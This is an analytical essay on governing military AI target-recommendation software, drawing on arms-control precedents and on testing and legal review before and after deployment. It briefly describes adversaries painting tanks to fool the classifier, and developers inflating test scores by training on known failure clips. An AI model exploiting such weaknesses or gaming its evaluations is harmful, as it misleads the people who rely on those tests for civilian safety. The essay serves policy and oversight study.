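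Each record is most useful when someone at another stage reads it. If the company discovers that its software confuses school buses with troop carriers, the warning has to pass from the test file to the contract, then to B's training course, and then to an officer looking at a screen. It can be lost at any handover. A rule requiring each recipient to confirm the known limits in writing would take little effort to follow, and it would prevent the company and the army from each claiming that the other was supposed to know.

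B also produces nearly all the evidence from deployment onwards, when mistakes can kill people. An outsider who could examine only A's half of the table would learn how the company intended the system to work.

Retirement, the last stage, may lead back to the first. Persi Paoli and Afina warn that states may sell or donate outdated AI to less advanced militaries, and that a system with learning capabilities may carry biases or strategic patterns from its original deployment. If B trained the example system on desert convoys, a new owner in a region of farms and forests would inherit rankings suited to a different war. A rule that treated retirement as the end of a system's life would not cover such transfers. Software is also harder to retire than a tank, because B can hand over a copy and keep using the original.

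### When a fielded system returns to development

The stages in the table overlap within the first month. While the company in A trains a new version, B's officers still use the old one, so the system is in development and in use at the same time. The officers may also be supplying the training data. If the company treats their approvals as correct answers, a hurried approval in March helps determine the rankings in April. An error in use then becomes an error in design, and the officer and the engineer may both fail to recognise it.

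Delegates raised part of the problem in 2018, when they asked whether a self-learning system would need a new legal review every time it changed itself. The group's conclusions required a review, where applicable, of modifications that significantly change how forces use an existing weapon. That wording would probably not cover most monthly updates, because retraining might move a different kind of vehicle to the top of the list while B kept using the software for the same purpose.

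Assaad and Hepworth treat updates as maintenance within the deployment stage, though they note that the model may need recertification. Dorsey and colleagues call for reassessment after significant modifications. If states classify an update as routine maintenance, it will receive little scrutiny. But if every update counted as development and triggered the full set of duties, an army might put off retraining and keep a model that no longer recognises the enemy's vehicles.

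States could avoid some of this by attaching duties to each version rather than to the system as a whole. Each new version would go through its own short sequence of development, testing and acceptance, while B's original decision about the system's purpose would stand until the purpose changed. How much retesting each update needs would still depend on the testing rules. But an investigator could tell which version was running on the day of a strike, who had accepted it and what had changed since the previous version.

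### When the early stages belong to civilian firms

The General Assembly's list of stages begins before design, yet the same resolution excludes AI in the civilian domain. This exclusion causes no problem for a weapon that an army commissions from the start, but it means the resolution doesn't cover the training of the general-purpose model in the example system.

Monitoring the computers would fill only part of this gap. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation whose need for power and cooling could help with monitoring. But the same cluster may do both commercial and military work, so an observer might learn that someone was training a large model without learning its purpose. States have also been wary of burdening civilians. In 2018, the CCW group affirmed as a principle that its measures should not hamper peaceful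 uses of the technology.

Buyers may be able to influence earlier stages of a system's life than lawmakers can. Persi Paoli and Afina describe procurement as a form of "soft law", because an army can make transparency, explainability and safety conditions of a contract. B has no authority over a foreign developer, but it can refuse to buy the example system without a description of the underlying model's training and known failures. The company in A would then have to get that information from the developer.

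The more the developer wants the business, the more likely it is to cooperate. A large military might get what it asks for, while a small one could be turned away. A developer would find it harder to refuse if many states demanded the same documents, and an international regime could provide an agreed list without regulating civilian AI directly. The list would not affect a developer that lets anyone download its model and has no contract with the company in A.

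### The checklist objection

Dorsey and colleagues favour governing military AI across its whole lifecycle, but they warn that the language of stages could become another procedural checklist. A framework that lists the stages without specifying meaningful oversight may give an appearance of responsibility without constraining harmful uses. The table for the example system could fail in this way, because B could complete every row and still give its officers ten seconds to judge each target.

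Dorsey and colleagues propose documentation that begins in the planning phase and continues throughout the system's life. Organisations would record the intended uses and the assumptions behind them, the test methods, the known limits, who is accountable, how humans reviewed the outputs and what they learned in operation. If B struck a school bus, investigators could use these records to find out whether the company had tested the software on buses, whether it had told B the results and whether the officer had seen them. Dorsey and colleagues think such records would give practical meaning to abstract terms like "explainability" and "traceability". B could also use the records to compare the system's actual performance with what it had expected.

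This answers the worry about blame better than the worry about checklists, because an army can complete every document and still make a bad decision. Records constrain people only if a missing or alarming one has consequences. B's own rules could, for example, keep a new version out of service until an official outside the project had accepted its test results, or suspend the system when its error rate in the field exceeded the rate in the acceptance test. Dorsey and colleagues call for incident reporting and continuous evaluation, which would supply the information for such decisions, but they do not specify who should have the power to stop a system. B could give that power to an independent office within its defence ministry, though other states would have to rely on B's word that the office used it.

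## What chemical, biological, missile and cyber agreements show

In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915 the German army got the same effect with an object the rule didn't name, releasing chlorine from canisters. The wording technically allowed this, according to Lamberth and Scharre in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter version of their 2022 study.

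The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons entirely, defines them by their intended purpose. It is the closest existing model for a regime based on function and lifecycle stage.

### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) came into force in 1997 and has 193 parties. Under its "general purpose criterion", every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a purpose the treaty permits, such as industry, farming, medicine, law enforcement or protection against gas. Chlorine, for example, is legal for treating water but counts as a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a town. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that prohibition is the default, so the ban also covers chemicals not yet invented.

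Inspectors can't observe intentions, so the treaty adds a test they can apply to what they find. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, calls this test the principle of consistency. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the type and quantity of a chemical must suit the peaceful purpose its owner gives for it. A pesticide company with fifty tonnes of a chemical that isn't used to make any pesticide would have to justify holding it.

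This test carries over only partly to software. Quantity means little because software is easy to copy, but type still matters. For example, a road authority has no use for training images of camouflaged missile launchers. The treaty also counts each component of a chemical weapon as a weapon, even if its owner stores the chemical and the shell separately. A similar rule for AI would cover an attack module that State B stored separately.

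The CWC also covers most of a weapon's lifecycle. Parties may not develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must declare and destroy any they have. The OPCW carries out most of its routine inspections at factories, storage sites and destruction plants, where inspectors have something physical to examine.

To decide which factories must report, the treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Under the guidelines that the OPCW (2019) reproduces, states considering a chemical for Schedule 1 take into account whether anyone has already made or used it as a weapon, and whether it poses a high risk for other reasons. The duties get lighter as civilian use grows:

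| Group | Examples | Civilian use | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, ricin | Little or none | At most one tonne per state, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, which goes into mustard gas and some inks | Limited | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |
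| Unlisted organic chemicals | Most of the industry's products | Very large-scale | Plants declare production above 200 tonnes a year |

The ban covers more chemicals than the schedules list. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The purpose test already made the attack illegal, but states took until June 2020 to bring Novichoks under Schedule 1. A regime for military AI could similarly combine a broad rule about purpose with a narrower list of applications that trigger declarations. The rule would then cover unlisted applications even if states argued over the list for years.

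### The inspection record

By August 2015 the OPCW had completed 3,000 inspections of chemical plants, an average of roughly 165 a year. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that more than 80 of the treaty's members had plants under the system.

The figures for destruction are more impressive. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, states declared 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous weapons and 1,811 tonnes of less lethal ones. Inspectors made 2,053 visits to 46 destruction sites. Fourteen states declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful work. NACWC's *Demilitarisation* records that a plant in Kentucky processed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains that the treaty's drafters intended destruction to take ten years, so it finished sixteen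 years late.

States that suspect a violation have a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Under the rules described in *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), any party can request one in another party's territory, it can begin at twelve hours' notice, and the suspected state can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. Yet no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser that finds nothing is embarrassed and may face a request in return.

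Syria is the worst known case of cheating. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Russian and American pressure and the threat of air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Bashar al-Assad's government gave up a large declared stockpile but kept using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia shielded its ally in the UN Security Council.

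Inspectors learned of much of what they had missed only after Assad fell in December 2024. According to the OPCW (2026), chemical weapons experts from the old regime gave information that led to a site with undeclared items. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* mentions evidence of nerve agent at another undeclared location. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

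Russia's war in Ukraine has tested the treaty's rule on purpose, which lets police use tear gas but forbids it as a method of warfare. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. The OPCW at first called the evidence from both sides insufficiently substantiated, but later that year its laboratories found the tear gas CS in samples from a Ukrainian trench. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of allegations worldwide.

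This record supports the purpose test better than it supports using inspection to catch a determined cheat. Inspectors reliably confirmed the destruction of whatever governments showed them, but they missed aerial bombs that Assad's government hid, and software files are far easier to hide than bombs.

### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has a similar purpose test. Parties may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. But the treaty has no inspectors and no formal way to verify compliance. Its parties voluntarily exchange annual reports, and its support unit had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues described it.

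The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention but violated it. Its Biopreparat program ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. They produced anthrax and smallpox in large quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western governments learned how big the program was from two scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992.

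In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, VEREX, to find out whether verification was technically possible. VEREX examined 21 measures. Some could be done remotely, such as surveying scientific publications, exchanging declarations and taking satellite images. Others needed access to a site, such as interviews, sampling, audits of records and continuous monitoring by instruments. The experts reported in 1993 that no single measure could conclusively distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, but that combining some of them could increase confidence.

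Negotiators then spent more than six years on a legally binding protocol. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. Wasil and colleagues report two American objections. A cheating state could still have hidden significant work in facilities it did not have to declare, and inspections might have exposed companies' proprietary information. Both objections can be right. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also make anthrax, so an inspector may learn a company's trade secrets and still not know what the fermenter made last month.

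The example system has the same problem. An inspector who read its code would learn how the company in A makes its product and how B finds targets, both of which are worth stealing. The inspector still wouldn't know which version B runs in wartime. VEREX's conclusion probably applies as well. Test results, update records and interviews would each be weak evidence alone, but a state that had to falsify all of them consistently would be more likely to be caught.

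Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect Biopreparat on the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification. That is plausible, but the comparison with chemical weapons doesn't prove it. Biopreparat posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, so inspectors might have left its plants with only suspicions.

### A function that can be measured

The Missile Technology Control Regime shows that states can turn a purpose into numerical limits. Seven industrial countries set it up in 1987 as an informal arrangement among exporters. Members normally refuse to export any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was meant to fit the regional conflicts in which someone might use one. The rule is functional because it applies equally to ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and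 space launchers.

A measurable rule still needed interpretation. China's M-11 missile had an advertised range of about 280 km with a payload of about 800 kg, which put it just outside the limit. The United States argued that it would fly further with a lighter payload, and in 1994 China agreed that a missile's "inherent capability" counted. The phrase "capable of" in paragraph 25 raises a similar question. But engineers can calculate how a missile's range grows as its payload shrinks, which gave the two governments a way to settle the argument.

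The numerical limits also became outdated. Chemical and biological warheads can weigh far less than 500 kg, so in 1993 the members extended the controls to missiles of any size intended to deliver them, which meant judging intent again. The threshold also came to cover large surveillance drones, which nobody had in mind in 1987. In 2020 the United States announced that it would stop applying the presumption of refusal to the slower ones. Even so, Lamberth and Scharre count the regime among the informal agreements that have had some success.

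The example system has no obvious equivalent of a missile's range and payload. The size of the underlying model is a poor guide to its military function. Accuracy on a set of test videos is measurable, but capping it wouldn't reduce the danger the way capping a missile's range does, because software that identifies vehicles badly may kill more civilians than software that does it well. States could set a minimum standard of accuracy instead, but that would be a safety standard and wouldn't stop anyone from acquiring the capability.

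### The precedent for software

States have been trying to apply arms control to software for more than 25 years. Persi Paoli and colleagues date the effort to 1998, when Russia sponsored the first UN General Assembly resolution on information technology and international security. In 2015, a group of government experts from twenty countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace.

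The norms concern conduct and its effects. States should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency response teams or let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should also protect supply chains and report software vulnerabilities responsibly. None of these norms depends on a particular kind of malicious code, so they have remained unamended through a decade of technical change. All UN members endorsed them again in 2021.

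Compliance has been much worse. In December 2015, a few months after the experts finished, hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out.

The eleven norms have not led to a binding treaty on state behaviour in cyberspace. Russia has long wanted one, while the United States and its allies have preferred to apply existing law. The UN convention on cybercrim​e that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 deals with criminals, not armed forces. In July 2025 states agreed to create a permanent UN forum to continue the discussion.

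This is the closest precedent for military AI, and it suggests that states can agree fairly quickly on a functional rule for software if breaking it has no consequences. Military AI may be harder to govern, because the victim of a cyberattack usually knows something has happened and can search for traces. People who live near a bombed vehicle can't tell whether an analyst or the example system put it on the target list.

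### Why arms control succeeds or fails

Scharre and Lamberth explain the historical record by how desirable and how feasible arms control was, and an agreement has its best chance when both are high. Arms control is desirable to states when a weapon's horror, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and threats to stability, outweighs its military value. It is feasible when the rule is clear, states can comply with it, they can see whether others comply, and only a few states need to cooperate for it to work.

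Military value is the most important factor in whether states find arms control desirable. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but states that have them keep them because no other weapon can replace them. Gas is also useful, since it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but most states judged that the suffering and likely retaliation outweighed its advantages.

Fear of retaliation matters more than legal form in determining whether an agreement works. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to whether it works, and they point out that Assad gassed people who could not retaliate in kind. In their later article, they cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Accidents can start this process, as when Britain and Germany held back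 from bombing each other's cities until August 1940, when German crews hit central London by mistake and Britain bombed Berlin in response.

These criteria explain the past better than they predict the future, because they are not weighted and a weapon's military value is often clear only after a war. They do give a reason not to rely on one ban's success as evidence that another would work, since many successful bans covered weapons that armies barely wanted.

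Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements for dual-use technologies: the chemical and biological treaties, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the American–Russian START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports. They conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need strong verification. They also find that agreements have to adapt to new technology, that states are more willing to join if they share in the technology's peaceful benefits, and that inspectorates depend on others for enforcement.

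They don't point out that in several of their cases, people with inside knowledge, or with contacts who had it, revealed what routine checks had not. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, defectors exposed Biopreparat, and Assad's former experts helped inspectors find what he had hidden. In the example system, the people with inside knowledge would be the company's engineers and B's officers, so protecting employees who report violations may matter as much as a right of inspection.

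### What military AI has and what it lacks

Military AI partly meets the condition of clarity. States can name a dangerous function without naming a technology, as they did in paragraph 25, and the chemical treaty shows that a purpose test can last for decades. Lifecycle duties such as testing and record-keeping also help because they apply mainly in peacetime, when Scharre and Lamberth think complicated rules are more likely to hold than in war. Their main examples, though, are treaties between only two states.

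The number of states that would have to agree is a harder problem. The United States and China lead in the technology and could do much by agreeing with each other. But a company can build the example system from a downloaded model, so an agreement between only those two states would leave out many possible makers and buyers. Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles were easier to control in this respect because few states could build them.

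On desirability, the prospects are poor for most functions. Armies expect AI to make them faster, and many already use it to find targets. AI also causes no distinctive injury. A missile kills in the same way whether or not software ranked the target, so campaigners can't point to anything as repellent as blindness or choking. Nuclear command is probably an exception, because a false alarm there threatens every government, including the one whose software caused it.

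The biggest gap is in verification. Inspectors can weigh chemical stockpiles, and engineers can calculate a missile's range. Target-ranking software has no comparable quantity to measure, and its owner can replace it overnight. If states can't detect violations, they can't make their own restraint depend on the restraint of others. Many earlier agreements lasted because states could do this.

Monthly retraining also makes accidental violations likely. If an update caused the example system to rank ambulances highly as targets, B's enemy might think B was attacking them deliberately and abandon its own limits, much as Britain did in 1940. B could show that the attack was an error only if it had kept a record of the update and let its enemy, or someone the enemy trusted, examine that record.

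## Testing and legal review before deployment

State B has its best chance to stop an update that ranks ambulances as targets before any officer uses it. At that point, engineers can test whether the software works, and lawyers can assess whether B may lawfully use it. The lawyers need the engineers' test results, because nobody can judge whether software distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones without evidence of how often it fails.

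### From specification to approval

Assaad and Hepworth define each part of TEVV, the engineers' technical checks. Test and evaluation assess a system's performance, reliability and safety. Verification checks whether the system complies with a specification or regulation, and developers often do it internally. Validation checks whether the system meets the needs of the customer and others affected. If the example system recognised lorries as the contract required, but B's officers needed to know which lorries carried ammunition, it would pass verification and fail validation.

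Testing and legal review begin with a specification, which has to define an error. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that decision-support systems often lack clear criteria for success. Suppose the contract lets the software wrongly flag one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles. If B's drones film 10,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones in a day, the software will flag about 10 of each, so about half of the target list will be civilian. A limit of one error per 1,000 recommended targets would be far stricter, allowing about one error per million civilian vehicles in the same traffic. The specification also needs a limit on missed military vehicles, because otherwise the software could meet either limit by flagging nothing.

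Next, testers need drone footage that the company did not use in training, with a correct answer for every vehicle. Someone should establish those answers independently, for example by driving known vehicles past the drone. If analysts just guess from the video, software that makes the same mistakes they do will score well. The footage should include many of the vehicles that B most needs to get right, such as ambulances and school buses, even if they are rare on the road.

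In laboratory tests, engineers replay recorded drone footage, blur it, add smoke and try to fool the software with decoys. In field trials, they then fly drones over real vehicles, in conditions where radio links drop out and dust covers the lens. These trials are slower and more expensive, but they reveal problems that do not appear in a clean recording.

Tests with operators come next. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes: automation bias, where people accept a computer's output without questioning it, and algorithmic aversion, where they reject it because it came from an algorithm. Testers can plant wrong rankings among the right ones and count how many of each the officers reject. The result will probably be too favourable, since officers who expect planted errors check more carefully than officers who haven't seen an error for a month. B also can't multiply the software's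 error rate by the officers' error rate to get the risk of a wrong strike, because a blurred image that misleads the software may mislead the officer too.

Finally, an official who did not build the system compares the results with the specification and approves the software, rejects it or restricts its use. The approval should state which version and conditions the tests covered. The example system's approval lasts only until the company retrains the model.

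### Why methods for conventional weapons fall short

The example system can't be tested in the same way as artillery shells. An engineer who fires shells successfully in arctic cold and desert heat can reasonably expect them to work in mild weather, and because the design stays the same for years, a sample from each batch shows how the rest will perform. But a model that recognises lorries at noon and at midnight may fail at dusk, and next month's version may fail under different conditions. Testing more copies of the same version doesn't help, because they are all identical.

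Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, where terrain varies and civilians come and go. Simulations can't fully reproduce these conditions either. Assaad and Dorsey also doubt that engineers can build in safeguards for proportionality, the legal weighing of expected civilian harm against military advantage. They warn that developers may optimise for technical performance, which is measurable, rather than for compliance with the law.

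Assaad and Dorsey disagree with those in the field who conclude that traditional TEVV no longer suits complex AI. They think the methods need amending and that the larger problem is developers and armies sidelining tests to deploy sooner. They may be right about many present systems, but even an army that took its time would struggle to collect enough evidence to show the low error rates that targeting requires.

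### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers show the software *n* vehicles and it makes no errors. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. Testers therefore need about 3,000 error-free trials to show with 95% confidence that the software makes fewer than one error in 1,000. They need about 4,700 trials if one error occurs and about 6,300 if two occur.

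Good software can fail this test by chance. A version with a true error rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still make at least one error in 3,000 trials about 26% of the time.

The figure of 3,000 also covers only one operating condition. If B expects to fly over four kinds of terrain, in three kinds of weather, by day and by night, it has 24 conditions and needs 72,000 trials. A computer can replay that many clips quickly, but people have to collect them first. A team that staged 20 trials a day would spend 150 days on each condition and almost ten years on all 24. If B repeated all the trials after every monthly update, it would need 864,000 a year.

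If B spread 3,000 trials evenly across all 24 conditions, each condition would get 125. If no errors occurred, the results would support an average error rate below one in 1,000 over that mixture, but the upper bound for any single condition would be about 24 in 1,000. If B then fought a winter campaign, mostly at night, the average would be of little use to its commanders.

It is also easy to miscount trials. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same lorry, they amount to about one trial. Twenty lorries from one convoy, filmed on one afternoon, amount to little more than one.

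### When the battlefield differs from the test

The bound on the error rate applies only to vehicles drawn from the same mixture as the test set. Suppose the software's only error is mistaking buses with covered windows for troop carriers, which it does 10% of the time. If one test clip in 200 shows such a bus, the overall error rate is one in 2,000, well within the limit. If B then attacks a town that people are leaving by bus, and one vehicle in five is a bus with covered windows, the same software has an error rate of one in 50. Another 100,000 trials with the old mixture would only make B more confident in the one-in-2,000 figure, which is wrong for the town.

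Enemies make this worse because they can deliberately exploit failures. If B's opponent discovers a paint pattern that makes a tank look like a civilian lorry, it can paint every tank that way. A failure that never appeared in testing could then happen nearly every time.

Some errors come from information that image tests don't examine. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war in Iran, after reportedly outdated data labelled it a military facility. Perfect image recognition would not have corrected the label, whether or not software proposed the target. Testers of the example system should therefore give it old and contradictory records as well as poor footage, and check whether it warns the officer.

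A test result is still useful if everyone treats it as applying only to the conditions tested. B's approval could cover deserts and farmland in daylight and exclude towns until someone has tested the software there. The limits on use would have to keep commanders within those conditions.

### Retesting after an update

B can't repeat years of field trials every month, but it can reuse much of the earlier work. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same 72,000 clips and look only at the clips where the two disagree. If there are 300 of these, a few analysts could examine them in a day or two. The method misses errors that both versions make, so it can only supplement the full tests. Testers should also compare each new version with the last one that went through full trials, because twelve small monthly changes can add up to a large one.

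Test footage loses its value with use. If the company learns which clips its software got wrong and trains on similar ones, its score may rise without any improvement in the field. B should withhold some clips from the company and replace them regularly. Even with fresh clips every month, repeated attempts weaken the test. A version with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of making no errors in the test, so a company that submitted twelve such versions in a year would have a 46% chance that at least one would pass.

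A testing rule could match the effort to the kind of change:

| Change to the example system | Technical tests | Legal review |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining, same use | Full laboratory set, withheld clips, comparison with the last fully tested version | Only if results fall outside the limits the lawyers set |
| New region, season or camera | Laboratory tests with matching footage, short field trial | Check that the earlier review covers the new conditions |
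| New category of target | Laboratory tests, field trial, tests with officers | New review |
| Different underlying model | The whole sequence | New review |
| Direct connection to a weapon | The whole sequence, including the weapon | New review |

Faults will still turn up after approval. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest recalls like those in the car industry, in which a supplier withdraws a faulty application and blocks its use until the fault is fixed. They note that the supplier would have to monitor the software continuously, which an army may not allow. B may also be unwilling to let a foreign company switch off its software during a battle. B could instead keep the previous approved version installed and return to that version when a fault appears.

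### Legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to determine, starting when they study or develop a weapon, whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. States that buy weapons have this duty too, so B would have to do its own review even if A's lawyers had already approved the software. Reviewers typically consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether forces can direct it at a military target. Only the last question is likely to be a problem for the example system, and the answer depends heavily on test results.

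The Protocol has more than 170 parties, but outside observers know of only about twenty to thirty states that review new weapons regularly. Those states seldom publish the results. The United States is not a party, though it reviews weapons under its own policy. Assaad and Dorsey say the duty to review new weapons arguably reflects customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol, but they acknowledge that scholars disagree. Settling that debate would not make the reviews more visible to other states.

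States also disagree about whether decision-support systems count as means or methods of warfare. There seems to be good reason to include software like the example system, because it determines which vehicles an officer considers first, and perhaps which ones the officer considers at all. One can argue that such software doesn't count because the officer makes the decision, and armies don't send every map and pair of binoculars for legal review, but those tools don't propose whom to attack.

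A legal review of the example system should cover its planned use as well as the software, including how many targets it will propose each day and how long an officer will have for each. Approval for 20 targets a day shouldn't extend to 500. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generate targets, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review. They think the problem was how forces used the systems, at a speed and scale that made it harder to comply with the law.

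Assaad and Dorsey also argue that one review before deployment is no longer enough for software that keeps changing, and suggest continuous or repeated review. A change in how the software is used can matter as much as a change in its code. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators who experimented with it later used it for targeting. Such a shift can happen without a purchase or new version that would prompt lawyers to review the software again.

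An army may not have enough lawyers to review every monthly update. The lawyers could instead set limits in the first review, such as the permitted targets, the places of use and the highest acceptable error rate. Engineers would check each new version against those limits and call the lawyers back if it broke one. A yearly legal review on a fixed date could catch changes like Maven's, which engineers checking new versions might never notice.

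### US Directive 3000.09

The best-known national policy that combines testing with legal review is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed what it should change.

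Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon system normally needs two senior approvals, each from three officials. Before formal development, officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that testing plans exist and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, officials check the test results, the training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring changes in the system's data, use and surroundings. Testing must include realistic enemy countermeasures.

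The Department of Defense text exempts several kinds of weapon from senior approval, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. Semi-autonomous weapons must still go through testing and legal review. The deputy secretary can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need.

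If B adopted the same policy, the example system would probably not need the senior reviews, because B's officers approve each strike. Under the glossary, weapons that use autonomy to point out possible targets to operators, or to prioritise selected ones, are semi-autonomous if an operator still chooses what to engage. The software might fall outside the policy entirely, because the directive doesn't apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs force should count as a weapon system in its own right. But its proposed definition keeps the "select and engage" test, so it would still leave out the example system in its original arrangement.

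The directive's rules on updates would be easier to adopt. A modified autonomous weapon needs new senior approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the old approval no longer covers them. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features have not got worse. But the directive itself sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials. It assigns a Pentagon office to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The officials deciding on a weapon have to judge which changes are "substantial".

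Outsiders can't easily tell how well the process works. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that a Pentagon spokesperson had said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the senior review. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the department would not disclose whether any particular system had been through it since. Few weapons may have qualified, or the exemptions may have covered most of them.

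Congress may make the process more durable. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved a draft in June that would require the reviews by law, specify testing criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. Without enough testers, the required tests could become a formality.

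### What an international testing protocol could contain

No international standard sets out how an army should test target-ranking software. Persi Paoli and colleagues sketched a certification process for military AI in 2020, with five features:

- Developers involve the users and others who will rely on the system early, to make sure that it meets a real need.
- Testers play the part of an enemy and try to make the system fail.
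- Everyone in the chain of command who decides whether to use the system receives training on its limits, along with those who operate it.
- The certificate states the permitted uses, much like the "acceptable use terms" in a software contract.
- Certification continues as the technology and its surroundings change.

The sketch is a sensible outline but doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. A protocol could set minimum evidence for each cluster of uses. For software that recommends targets, it might require developers to define error based on recommended targets, run a minimum number of independent trials for each operating condition, test on clips the developer has never had access to, and include trials with the people who will use the system. Every certificate would report the number of trials and errors in the same format, so a buyer could see that "99.9% accurate" rested on 125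 clips from each kind of terrain.

States could also recognise one another's test results, which would save the most work in laboratory testing. If a laboratory in state A had run the agreed tests properly, state B could accept its figures and spend its money on field trials over its own terrain, with its own officers. B would still need to do its own legal review, because its treaty obligations and planned uses may differ from A's. In civil aviation, states already generally recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if these meet agreed minimum standards, but the treaty behind that arrangement doesn't cover military aircraft.

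A protocol could start as a voluntary standard. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that International Organization for Standardization standards started as voluntary and later became legal or commercial requirements in some countries. They also suggest that the CCW draft a model national directive for states to copy, as other bodies have done with model laws on firearms and the arms trade. They propose a review about every five years, which now looks too slow because the United States has moved to yearly reviews.

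States that buy military AI would probably gain the most from an agreed testing protocol. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) expects most states to buy or license advanced military AI rather than develop it. A small ministry may not know which tests to demand from a supplier, and the protocol would list them.

### Secrecy, differing missions and urgency

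Armies have good reason to keep test results secret. If B's enemies read that the example system misses tanks under a certain kind of netting, they would know which netting to buy. Publishing the test footage would also be a problem, because developers could train on it.

States could share a protocol for collecting footage, labelling it and counting errors while each kept its own clips and detailed results. Argüello proposes exchanges on testing and legal review for military AI, similar to the peer reviews and advisory missions that have helped states improve nuclear safety and security without necessarily disclosing sensitive information. B's experts could discuss how they build a test set without revealing what is in it. Keeping this material private answers the objection to shared methods, but other states would still have to trust B's certificate unless someone independent checked the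 test records.

Another objection is that military missions differ too much for a common standard. A navy searching for warships in the open ocean meets few civilian vessels that look like warships, while an army in a city may see hundreds of civilian vehicles for every military one. A single pass mark could be stricter than necessary at sea but too loose to be safe in the city.

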